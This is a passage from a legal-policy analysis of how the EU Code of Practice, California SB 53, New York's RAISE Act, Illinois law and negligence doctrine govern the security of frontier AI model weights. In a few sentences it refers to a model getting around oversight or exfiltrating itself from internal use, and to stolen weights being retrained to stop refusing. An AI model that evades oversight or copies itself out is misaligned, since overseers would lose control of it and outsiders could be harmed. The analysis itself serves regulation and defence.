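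The qualifier "as appropriate" matters most for confidential computing, which RAND reserves for SL4, the level meant to defend against routine state operations. A signatory whose Security Goal covers only criminals and insiders could argue that the technique is not appropriate for it, and that leaving it out is therefore not a deviation that needs special justification. Even if that is right, the qualifier applies only to the control. The signatory must still prevent unauthorised access to the weights during use, and its Model Report must describe how its defences meet the Security Goal. A signatory whose goal includes state attackers will find it much harder to justify leaving out confidential computing.

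The encryption item awkwardly uses "always" and "as appropriate" in the same clause. "Always" would mean nothing if "as appropriate" let a company choose whether to encrypt at all. The better reading is that a company must encrypt unless it has a good reason not to, such as when the weights are from an early checkpoint of a model that can't yet do much. The objective on external reviews has a second qualification: it applies only if the company's own expertise is inadequate.

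The appendix's vague adjectives give companies at least as much discretion as the phrase "as appropriate" does. Updates must be "regular", passwords "strong" and red-teaming "frequent". The only numerical minimums in the appendix are the 256 bits and the six months. RAND, by comparison, calls for staff devices to install security updates within seven days at SL2, and critical ones within two days at SL3. A company that updated its software every three months would be doing so regularly, but would be unlikely to stop ten professional hackers that way.

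The drafters deliberately left most numbers out of the Code. In the European Commission's third draft, the chairs told readers not to expect key performance indicators in the final version, and wrote that avoiding unnecessary metrics would make the measures harder to circumvent. They also wanted developers to understand clearly how to meet each measure. These aims conflict over a term like "regular", which is hard to circumvent but leaves a security team unable to tell when an update is late.

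### Which security level the list reaches

Nobody seems to have published an item-by-item comparison of the final appendix with RAND's security levels. METR's sample framework summarised the required security as at least SL3, but it was based on the third draft. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared developers' policies with Measure 6.2 and noted that Anthropic had deployed Claude Sonnet 4.5 under "ASL-3", which is a level on Anthropic's own scale and different from RAND's SL3.

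The table matches each control with the closest one in RAND's lists. Some matches are rough. Where the table gives a range, the level depends on how well the company carries out the control.

| Part | Control | "As appropriate"? | Closest RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Network access controls | No | SL1 to SL3 |
| 4.1 | Email filtering | No | SL2 |
| 4.1 | Removable media policy | No | SL2 |
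| 4.1 | Regular software updates | No | SL1 to SL3 |
| 4.2 | Registry of copies | No | SL2 |
| 4.2 | Access management and copying alerts | No | SL2 |
| 4.2 | 256-bit encryption | Yes | SL2 |
| 4.2 | Decryption only to non-persistent memory | No | No direct match |
| 4.2 | Confidential computing | Yes | SL4 |
| 4.2 | Physical access limits and inspections | No | SL2 to SL3 |
| 4.3 | Authorised access, checked every six months | No | SL2 |
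| 4.3 | Review of interface software | No | SL3 |
| 4.3 | Hardened interfaces, such as rate limits | No | SL3 |
| 4.3 | Fewer people with non-hardened access | No | SL3 |
| 4.4 | Background checks | No | SL3 |
| 4.4 | Insider-threat training | No | SL3 |
| 4.4 | Sandboxes around models | No | No direct match |
| 4.4 | Checks for tampering with training data | No | No direct match |
| 4.5 | External security reviews | Yes | SL2 |
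| 4.5 | Red-teaming | Yes | SL2 to SL3 |
| 4.5 | Bug bounties | Yes | SL2 |
| 4.5 | Testing of staff integrity | No | SL4 |
| 4.5 | Channels for outsiders to report flaws | No | SL2 |
| 4.5 | Intrusion detection on all networks and devices | No | SL1 to SL2 |
| 4.5 | Security team to handle incidents | No | SL1 to SL2 |

Most of the controls fall at SL2 or SL3, but averaging them would be misleading because each of RAND's levels includes everything in the levels below it. One SL4 control can't make up for a missing SL2 one. The appendix lacks the SL2 ban on keeping weights on laptops and the SL2 review of suppliers' security. It also lacks several of the main SL3 controls, including a few central storage locations, two-person approval for changes to sensitive code, and two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold if the other fails completely.

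The most serious gap concerns suppliers. Appendix 4 requires background checks on some contractors but includes no control covering the security of the companies that employ them. RAND describes how hackers reached the American retailer Target through its heating and ventilation contractor, and an AI developer depends on far more outside software and hardware than a retailer does.

A company that did exactly what the list requires would therefore probably end up between SL2 and SL3, closer to SL3 in its protection against insiders than against outside hackers. This is only an estimate, and RAND's experts disagreed about whether the SL3 list was slightly too strict or too lenient.

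Even so, the estimate matters legally because a signatory's defences must meet its Security Goal, and the minimum goal already includes the SL3 attacker. A signatory could therefore adopt all 25 controls and still fall short. To be safe, it would need to add protections such as supplier reviews and a second layer of defence.

The list is much less useful to a signatory that expects attacks from states. Besides confidential computing and integrity testing, RAND's SL4 includes physically separate storage, output limits built into the hardware, a security team of about 100 people and four independent layers of defence. The signatory would have to work out most of these measures for itself.

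## The state-law duty to publish and follow a security framework

The laws of California, New York and Illinois regulate weight security through one item in a document that each large frontier developer must write about its own practices. The developer decides how to protect its weights, publishes a description, and must then do what it described. None of the three laws contains anything like the Code's list of 25 controls.

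### One subject out of ten

The document is the frontier AI framework. Under section 22757.12 of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, each large frontier developer must write one, put it into practice, comply with it and publish it "clearly and conspicuously" on its website. The framework must cover the company's frontier models and describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects:

1. incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices
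2. setting thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments, and the adequacy of the mitigations, before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations
6. updating the framework
7. securing unreleased weights
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
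9. governing itself so that it carries out all these processes
10. managing catastrophic risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

The seventh item covers "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. California's law has no other rule on how to protect weights. It doesn't define "unreleased", though the word probably has the same broad meaning as in the Code.

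Other parts of a framework can contain commitments about weights. A company might promise under the third item to strengthen its security once a model can help make biological weapons. If it adopts a published security standard under the first item, it has to follow that standard. Self-exfiltration could come under the tenth item as well as the seventh. The company must comply with the whole framework, so it makes no legal difference where a promise appears.

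### The parts of the duty

The company must first have a written policy. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks, so a statement of values isn't enough. A company that secured its weights well but didn't document how would also break the law.

The company must also publish the framework where people can find it. California law doesn't require the company to get the state's approval for the framework or to send officials a copy.

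The duty to implement and comply with the framework has the most force. The major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, according to the legislature's findings. A company that broke a voluntary promise risked embarrassment and perhaps a claim under general consumer law, but now it also violates a statute written for the purpose. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI did this by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control. The allegation doesn't concern weights, but the same argument would apply to a company that promised to review access to its weights every 90 days and then stopped.

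At least once a year, the company must review the framework and update it "as appropriate". It may conclude that nothing needs to change.

If the company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material". Letting 200 people copy the weights instead of 20 would surely be material, while switching to a different brand of antivirus software probably would not.

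The law doesn't clearly require a company to announce a change to its framework before acting on it. If a company adopts a weaker rule on 1 March and publishes it on 31 March, then for 30 days the public sees a framework that the company no longer follows. This is probably allowed, because the 30-day period would otherwise have little purpose. One could argue, though, that the company must follow the published version until it replaces it, because the framework it must comply with is the same one it must publish. Under either reading, an amendment in March would not excuse a company that ignored its framework in February.

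The law also sets no test for the justification, so it would be enough for a company to say that the controls slowed its researchers down. Signatories to the Code must also justify weaker criteria, but the AI Office receives their explanation and can challenge it when enforcing the AI Act. In California, the main pressure on a company comes from how customers, journalists and its own staff react.

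### Misleading statements

SB 53 separately bars frontier developers of any size from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. Both rules cover statements made outside the framework, such as those in interviews and sales brochures.

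Statements about weight security will often count as statements about managing catastrophic risk, because the definition of that term includes risks from a developer's "storage" of a model. One such risk is that someone steals badly stored weights and uses the model to make a biological weapon. A frontier developer with $100 million in revenue may not falsely tell customers that it keeps its weights on an isolated network, even though it doesn't need a framework.

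A statement can be true and still mislead. Suppose a company announces that it encrypts all its weights, without disclosing that it keeps the keys in an ordinary file on the same server. Most people would wrongly conclude that a thief who broke into the server couldn't read the weights.

The law exempts a statement only if the speaker made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believes that the weights are on an isolated network, but has never asked the security team, meets the first condition but probably not the second.

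A large frontier developer must also publish a transparency report each time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report can be part of a longer document about the model. It must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework for that model. Those steps should include any special protection for the weights that the company promised in its framework.

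A company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only in-house, even though that model's weights may be the ones most worth stealing. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summary doesn't have to describe how the company secures its weights.

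### No required level of protection

None of these duties sets a minimum level of security. A company could state in its framework that researchers keep unreleased weights on their password-protected laptops. If that is true, and the company publishes the framework and reviews it every year, it has probably met the seventh requirement. The same company would fall far short of the Code's minimum Security Goal.

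The wording sets no minimum level of security, because each item only describes a subject that the company must write about. A lawyer could argue that some phrases imply a minimum. The seventh item refers to practices "to secure" the weights, and a password on a laptop would provide little security. The first item refers to industry best practices, and the fourth uses the word "adequacy". But the company only has to explain how it reviews the adequacy of its mitigations, and it judges that adequacy itself.

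The legislature's findings also suggest that the law contains no implied minimum standard. They describe the aim as "to create more transparency" and add that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care". The drafters evidently considered due care but did not make it a duty. New York's amended act contains nearly the same finding.

A company's framework must contain protocols to "mitigate" catastrophic risks, so the company probably couldn't announce that it takes no precautions, though a token precaution might satisfy the requirement.

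This makes the state-law duty mainly a duty to tell the public or a regulator how a company secures its models. The company must also follow the framework it has disclosed until it changes that framework, so two companies can have very different legal obligations under the same sentence of a statute.

### What a company may withhold

A detailed account of how a company protects its weights could help someone steal them. SB 53 therefore lets the company redact parts of the documents it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

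A company could reasonably withhold the location of the servers that hold its weights, or the names of the people who can copy them. It would have more trouble justifying removing the whole security section, since an attacker learns almost nothing from a statement that the company encrypts its weights. Embarrassment is not a permitted reason to withhold information, but the most embarrassing fact about a company's security may also be the most useful to an attacker. For example, a company could lawfully withhold the fact that one of its data centres still lacks an alarm for large transfers.

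The company could not use redactions to mislead readers. Suppose the full text reads "We encrypt all weights, except during experiments", and the company blacks out everything after the comma. Readers would think the promise had no exceptions. The company might have a good security reason for hiding the exception, but it would still need to reword the sentence or mark the gap clearly enough that nobody took the promise as absolute.

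The published version must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction. For example, a company might write that it removed the number of employees with direct access because the number would help attackers choose whom to bribe. If an explanation would reveal the secret, the company can give a vaguer one, or possibly none.

The company must keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 53 doesn't specify when the five years start, but the natural date is when the company publishes the redacted document. If investigators learn in 2029 that someone stole a model in 2027, they should still be able to find out what the company had promised at the time. But this section of SB 53 doesn't require the company to give officials a copy of the full text.

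Redacted commitments should still bind the company, because it must comply with the framework it wrote, and redacting the public copy doesn't change the original. If redaction removed the duty to comply, a company could avoid any commitment by redacting it.

These rules can unintentionally discourage companies from writing down detailed controls. A company that writes down a detailed control and redacts it must explain the redaction, keep the full text and follow the control, but it has none of these obligations if it never writes the control down. In California, a cautious lawyer might therefore recommend a short, general security section with nothing to redact.

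### Where New York and Illinois differ

All three laws cover the same ten subjects and have the same yearly review, 30-day rule, redaction rule and ban on misleading statements. They differ in timing, how much detail they require, and what state officials can do.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" the ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them |
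| Registration | None | Required by 1 January 2027; renewed every two years | Required from 1 January 2027; renewed every year |
| General power to make rules under the act | No | Yes | No |

New York's wording is stricter. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (Public.Law) requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject. A company can have an approach to a subject without having done much about it, but to describe how it handles the subject, it must refer to its practices. New York's legislature copied most of California's sentence word for word, so a court would probably assume it made these changes for a reason.

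In New York's law, the words "in detail" are likely to matter more than "handles". A company could meet California's requirement with two sentences about weight security, but two sentences would rarely be a detailed description. New York's wording still doesn't raise the required level of security, because a company could comply by describing weak security in detail.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has a narrower geographical scope in one respect, because it applies only to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Nearly any model sold online would qualify. But the framework duty would not cover a model trained, stored and used only in Texas, even if its weights were unreleased. If a few engineers worked on that model from Manhattan, the duty would probably apply, since the model would be developed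 partly in New York.

#### Registration and rulemaking

From 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The regulator is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

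The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did so in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or other information in it changes materially.

None of this directly protects weights, but the office will publish a list of registered companies, which will make a missing framework easier to notice. Without the list, outsiders often can't tell whether a private company has passed $500 million in revenue. The ownership list could also be useful if, for instance, an investor with ties to a foreign intelligence service bought 6% of a developer.

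The office's rulemaking power could matter more. Under section 1429, it may adopt rules "as needed" to implement the act. It may also consider further reporting or publication requirements, including one that companies send it their frameworks. Such a rule could give officials a copy of the security section before anything goes wrong, though the act doesn't settle whether they could demand the unredacted version.

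The office could probably also explain what "in detail" means. It might require each framework to name the attackers the company's defences are meant to stop, as the Code does with its Security Goal. A rule requiring every company to reach SL3 would be much harder to defend. A company could argue that the act only requires it to describe its security, so the rule would create a new duty instead of implementing an existing one. The office's power to add requirements expressly covers reporting and publication, which supports this argument.

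The office may take some time to use these powers. Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time hire, a deputy director, only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

New York's legislators have also proposed a second law. The bill, introduced at the end of October, would cover developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). It would bring in well-funded start-ups whose revenue is below the current laws' threshold.

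#### The later start in Illinois

Illinois follows California's wording. The enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which both chambers passed, uses "approaches" and omits "in detail". The framework duty begins on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the act takes effect. From then on, independent auditors will also be able to see the unredacted framework.

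The ban on misleading statements has no separate start date, so it appears to apply from 1 January 2027, a year before Illinois requires companies to have a framework. During that year, a company could arguably violate the Illinois act by falsely telling the public that it has followed a framework it published because California requires one. This is because the Illinois act defines a framework by its contents, not by the law that prompted it.

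Illinois also requires registration from 2027, with a statement much like New York's that companies must renew every year.

For most companies, the later date will make little practical difference because the same revenue and computing thresholds already apply in California. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that the three states have created a "de facto national compliance standard". Companies that publish one framework for the whole country will have to make it detailed enough for New York.

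### A vague passage and a specific one

The following two passages are invented. Each is the security section of a large frontier developer's framework.

The first company writes:

> We protect unreleased model weights with industry-leading measures, which may include encryption, access controls and monitoring, as appropriate to the risk.

The second company writes:

> We store unreleased model weights only on encrypted servers in our data centres. No more than 40 people may have direct access to them. We do not copy weights to another location unless two people approve, one of them from the security team. We review the list of people with access at least every 90 days. These controls are meant to stop a criminal group of about ten professionals, but we do not expect them to stop a foreign intelligence agency.

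The table shows how various events would affect each company's compliance with its own framework.

| Event | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| The company gives 55 people direct access | No breach | Breach |
| It reviews access after 120 days | No breach | Breach |
| It moves weights to another data centre with one person's approval | No breach | Breach |
| It stops encrypting its weights | Probably no breach, but "industry-leading" may now be misleading | Breach |
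| It decides to allow 80 people direct access | No change to the framework needed | Must change the framework, then publish and justify the change within 30 days |
| A foreign agency steals the weights although every control worked | No breach | No breach |

The first company has promised almost nothing, because "may include" allows it to use none of the listed measures and "as appropriate" allows it to decide when they are needed. Only "industry-leading" creates any legal risk. If the company's security were clearly worse than its rivals', California's Attorney General could argue that the phrase was misleading, though the company would reply that nobody takes such language literally.

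The passage itself may be unlawful in New York, where it could hardly count as a detailed description. New York's act lists failure to publish a "compliant document" as a ground for a civil penalty, so the Attorney General could act before any theft or broken promise. The argument would be harder to make in California, but one could still object that a list of measures the company "may" use doesn't describe how it approaches security.

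The second company has made several promises that an investigator could check against its records. It could be penalized for a late access review even if nobody had tried to steal anything, while the first company could have much worse security and face no penalty for the same delay.

The wording of a specific promise also matters. The second company promised to follow certain procedures, so a theft doesn't automatically put it in breach. If it had written "our weights never leave our data centres", a theft would have made that sentence false, even if the company had done everything it reasonably could. The company might still escape the ban on misleading statements by showing that the claim was reasonable when made, but the duty to comply with its framework has no such exception.

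The case is harder if an engineer secretly copies the weights to a personal drive. The company could argue that it kept its promise because it never authorised the copy. That would be a good argument if its systems normally blocked unapproved copying and the engineer found a way around them. But if the two-person rule existed only in a staff handbook and any of the 40 people could ignore it, the company would have trouble showing that it had implemented the rule.

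The second company could reduce its exposure without becoming vague. It could let the head of security approve temporary access for more than 40 people, if the company records each exception and ends it within a week. It could also redact the number 40 and explain that publishing it would help attackers. The limit would still apply, but only the company and anyone with access to the full text would know when the company had exceeded it.

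## "Reasonable" protection: a standard proposed and then removed

Two American bills would have required developers to protect their models to a reasonable level. California's governor vetoed the first in 2024. New York enacted the second in December 2025 and replaced it about three months later.

A reasonableness standard requires a company to take precautions suited to the risk but does not name them. A court or regulator judges afterwards whether the company did enough. The idea comes from negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives a well-known but disputed formula in which conduct is negligent if P × L > B, where P is the probability of harm, L is the size of the loss and B is the cost of preventing it.

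The "reasonable" protection standard makes a developer count the harm to outsiders. If controls cost $50 million a year and prevent an expected $100 million of loss, leaving them out is negligent, even if only $20 million of that loss would fall on the developer.

"Adequate" in EU law also depends on the risk, and in many cases it would lead to the same result as "reasonable." But a reasonableness standard lets a company leave a large risk in place if reducing it further would cost too much. The Code ties adequacy to the risk that remains, so a signatory that can't make that risk acceptable may not proceed, even if it has already bought every control that was worth the money.

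A duty to follow one's own policy can be weaker or stricter than a duty to take reasonable precautions. A company that truthfully publishes that it keeps weights on password-protected laptops probably complies with California's current law, but it would almost certainly fail a reasonableness test. A company that promised to review access every 90 days and took 120 has broken its promise, though its security may have been reasonable.

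### California's SB 1047

Section 22603(a)(1) of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required developers to implement "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" before starting to train a covered model. These protections were meant to prevent "unauthorized access to, misuse of, or unsafe post-training modifications of" the model and any derivatives the developer controlled, such as copies and fine-tuned versions. They had to be "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model", including those "from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors".

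An advanced persistent threat is a skilled, well-funded attacker that uses several routes into an organisation and tries to stay inside. People usually associate the term with state hackers, so by using it SB 1047 came much closer to naming them than the final EU Code does. SB 1047 required only reasonable protections, so a developer didn't have to defeat every such attacker.

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, as well as some expensive fine-tuned versions. It had no revenue threshold, so the duty could have applied to a well-funded start-up with no sales.

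SB 1047 also told courts what to look at when judging reasonable care:

- the quality of the developer's written safety and security protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risks

These considerations were "relevant but not conclusive". They formally applied only to "reasonable care", a phrase the security clause didn't use, but a court would probably have consulted them when interpreting that clause too. Developers also had to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), though they didn't have to follow it.

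An earlier draft offered more help by creating a state division that would have proposed model jury instructions, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). *Guide to SB 1047*, on the blog thezvi, notes that the final bill had no such division.

The Attorney General could have asked a court to order better security without waiting for a theft. Fines would have been available only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft of property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Stolen weights are arguably property, so a theft of weights alone might have been enough. The maximum fine for a first violation would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, which is $20 million if that computing power cost $200 million.

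In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, but he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

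In his veto message, Newsom didn't mention the security clause or the word "reasonable", and his objections are weak arguments against a duty to protect weights. It makes no difference to a thief whether the developer's customers used the model for medical decisions or for low-stakes writing. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so his objection to a size threshold can't explain why SB 53 doesn't require a particular level of security.

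### What New York passed and replaced

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used the same phrase about "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical" protections, but less directly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) included it in the definition of a "safety and security protocol", a document that a large developer had to write and implement before deploying a frontier model. A document describing unreasonable protections wouldn't have met the definition, so a developer that implemented one would still have broken the law.

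The protections had to reduce the risk of unauthorized access or misuse leading to "critical harm". This meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or through autonomous criminal conduct by an AI model. "Deploying" included the company's own use of the model, but not training or testing it. A company could therefore have trained its first frontier model before the duty began, whereas SB 1047 would have required protection from the start.

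The New York State Senate (2026) text repealed the whole article and put a new one in its place.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered companies | Trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such training | Trained or began training a frontier model; revenue above $500 million |
| Security | Protocol describes "reasonable" protections | Framework describes "in detail" how the company handles its cybersecurity practices |
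| What is protected | Frontier models the company controls | Unreleased weights |
| Dangers | Unauthorized access or misuse leading to critical harm | Unauthorized modification or transfer |
| Attackers | Include "sophisticated actors" | "Internal or external parties" |
| Duty to act | Implement the protocol and "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk of critical harm | Implement and comply with the framework |
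| Dangerous models | No deployment if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| State's access to the document | Redacted copy sent to officials; fuller copy on request | None automatically; the regulator may consider requiring it |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amendment also narrowed the kinds of incident that developers must report. But it improved the text by expressly covering insiders and tampering, and by requiring companies to "comply with" their frameworks as well as implement them.

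The June text was set to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, so that day was 19 March 2026. She signed the amendment on 27 March, so New York appears to have had a reasonableness rule in force for about a week.

In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes another passage, in which she promised frameworks with "standardized criteria". The amendment standardised the subjects that companies must write about, but it removed the required level of security rather than making it more specific.

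Politics probably mattered as much as drafting. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal copied almost word for word from SB 53. Legislators won back the phrase "in detail" and a 72-hour reporting deadline, but not the ban on releasing unsafe models.

### Arguments over the standard

The best argument for a reasonableness standard is that it adapts. If AI makes criminals more capable, reasonable security becomes more demanding without a new statute, while a fixed list of controls stays the same until someone revises it. Critics usually reply that courts adapt slowly and only when someone brings a case. That is a fair objection to relying on courts alone, but a regulator could publish guidance between cases, and a company's lawyers would start to worry well before a judgment.

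The standard also covers developers that promise little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some developers had committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments. Large developers in California must now publish a policy, but a weak one can satisfy the law. Publicity may shame a company that sells to banks and hospitals into improving, but it is less likely to work on one whose customers care mainly about price.

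Companies object that they can't know in advance what a court will call reasonable. Suppose a new control costs $30 million a year and a theft would do $5 billion of damage. One expert thinks the control would cut the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points. By that estimate it is worth $100 million a year, and omitting it would be negligent. Another expert thinks it would cut the chance by a tenth of a point, which makes it worth $5 million a year, so omitting it would be sensible. The company has to decide whether to add the control before it knows which expert the court will believe.

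The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the June text let the Attorney General decide what counted as an "unreasonable risk". This overstates the power, because the Attorney General would have had to persuade a court. But a company facing a possible $10 million fine may change its behaviour because of what an official believes, even if a court would disagree.

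Hindsight makes the uncertainty worse. After a theft, investigators know which weakness the thief exploited, and it seems obvious that the developer should have fixed it. Courts are supposed to judge a company on what it knew or should have known beforehand, and SB 1047's emphasis on documentation would have helped a careful developer show that its decisions were reasonable at the time. Judges and jurors may still find it hard to set aside their knowledge of the theft. The risk of hindsight bias is smaller when officials examine security before a theft, as both bills allowed.

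The most serious objection is that no settled practice exists to measure a developer against. The *International AI Safety Report* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so courts have had little occasion to rule on one. RAND's experts disagreed about what the higher security levels require. If judges compared developers only with each other, an industry with uniformly weak security would pass.

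In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although radios were not yet standard on tugs, because a whole industry can lag in adopting new devices. SB 1047 likewise made comparison with other developers relevant but not conclusive.

The lack of settled practice is also a much bigger problem at the top of RAND's scale than at the bottom. Experts may disagree about whether a developer needs four independent layers of defence, but keeping an unencrypted copy of a frontier model on a laptop is clearly unreasonable even without a settled industry standard. A reasonableness rule would probably have worked well against gross carelessness but given developers little guidance on stopping foreign intelligence agencies. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests something between a broad principle and a detailed rulebook for security,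 with regulators drawing on the expertise of national security agencies. A general duty with a short list of minimum controls would fit that description.

### What general law still requires

Removing the word "reasonable" from the RAISE Act left reasonableness standards in other laws unchanged. Section 1424 of the amended act, like the June text, preserves duties and remedies under other laws. SB 53's preemption clause, as summarised by the California Legislature, is aimed at city and county rules about frontier developers, not at the state's ordinary negligence law.

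*A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the four elements of a negligence claim: a duty to act prudently, a breach of that duty, causation and actual injury. In a hypothetical case, criminals steal a model's weights, train the model to stop refusing requests and use it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies.

The patient's family could probably establish a duty. An article in Lawfare explains that companies owe reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, and that developers may be liable for physical harm or property damage if they were negligent in "developing, storing, or releasing" a system. Weight security falls under "storing". The hospital would find it harder to recover lost income if the attack damaged nothing physical. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts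 should extend the duty to some economic and emotional injuries that foundation models cause.

To prove a breach, the family would compare the developer's conduct with that of a prudent expert. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that missing or brittle safeguards are evidence of carelessness, and cites legal scholars who would hold software companies liable when their software lacks reasonable security features.

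Causation is the hardest part to prove. The family would have to show that the criminals used the stolen model and that reasonable security would have prevented the theft. The developer could also argue that the criminals' own decision broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* discusses this defence for users who jailbreak a model (trick it into ignoring its restrictions), and argues that only sophisticated attacks should excuse a developer with weak safeguards. This reasoning fits theft even better, because weight security is meant to prevent theft. For its own purposes, the June RAISE text similarly held a developer responsible for another person's harmful act only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the act was reasonably foreseeable, and better design, security or safety protocols could have prevented it.

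Because negligence requires an injury, it can't make a developer fix a weakness that nobody has exploited yet. Legislatures could also narrow negligence liability, and Congress could override state law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes shielding participating developers from liability for users' misuse, or presuming that they took reasonable care unless a claimant proves otherwise. It would keep liability for a model that exfiltrates itself from internal use and harms outsiders. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* would instead treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, for which a company can be liable however careful it was.

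Contracts can require reasonable security or set more exact terms. A government agency or cloud company could insist on particular controls before doing business with a developer, and could demand proof of them before anything goes wrong. But a contract mainly protects the parties to it. The patient's family has no contract with the developer and usually couldn't enforce someone else's.

Consumer-protection law forbids deceptive claims about security, and sometimes poor security itself. In 2015 a federal appeals court confirmed, in a case against the hotel company Wyndham, that the Federal Trade Commission can treat weak data security as an unfair practice. The Commission must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. This resembles a reasonableness test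 and can apply before any injury occurs. However, the hackers in that case took guests' payment details. Stolen weights may contain no customer's data, and the people harmed may never have dealt with the developer, so the Commission's case would be less certain.

### Frameworks and the European list as evidence

A published framework could help prove what is reasonable, even though the laws that require it set no level of protection. A developer that wrote down a control and then ignored it would struggle to argue that the control was unknown or impractical. Its rivals' frameworks could show what similar companies can do. A court wouldn't have to treat any of these frameworks as decisive, since a company may promise more, or much less, than reasonable care requires.

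The EU's list could be useful in the same way. The Code doesn't bind American courts, but a claimant could point out that the developer had signed it and had agreed to keep a registry of every copy of its weights. If the registry it kept for its European regulator left out the server from which the weights were stolen, that would look careless to a California court too. The argument would be weaker for confidential computing, which the Code requires only "as appropriate", and for any control that the developer had replaced with an equally good one.

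A developer could cite the same list in its defence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that following an accepted standard, such as a future one from NIST, could help rebut a charge of recklessness. But the Code's list has no control for suppliers' security, so a developer that followed the whole list but lost its weights through a careless contractor would still have to explain why it hadn't checked the contractor.

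## Which weights and which acts the laws cover

The three state laws require a framework to describe practices that secure "unreleased model weights" against "unauthorized modification or transfer". They define "model weight" but not the other words. The Code also refers to "unreleased" parameters and does not define the term, but it specifies when protection ends. A narrow reading could exclude some of a developer's most valuable files, and even a broad reading excludes some harmful acts.

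### A model sold through an interface

A company that sells access to a model on its own servers, without letting anyone download it, has released the model in the everyday sense, and California's law sometimes uses the word that way. *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) requires a company that deploys a model to publish the model's "release date", and deploying includes letting customers use it. *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), an analysis of the bill, likewise refers to a transparency report "for each released model". If "unreleased" means "not yet on sale", the company could stop describing how it secures the weights once the model launches.

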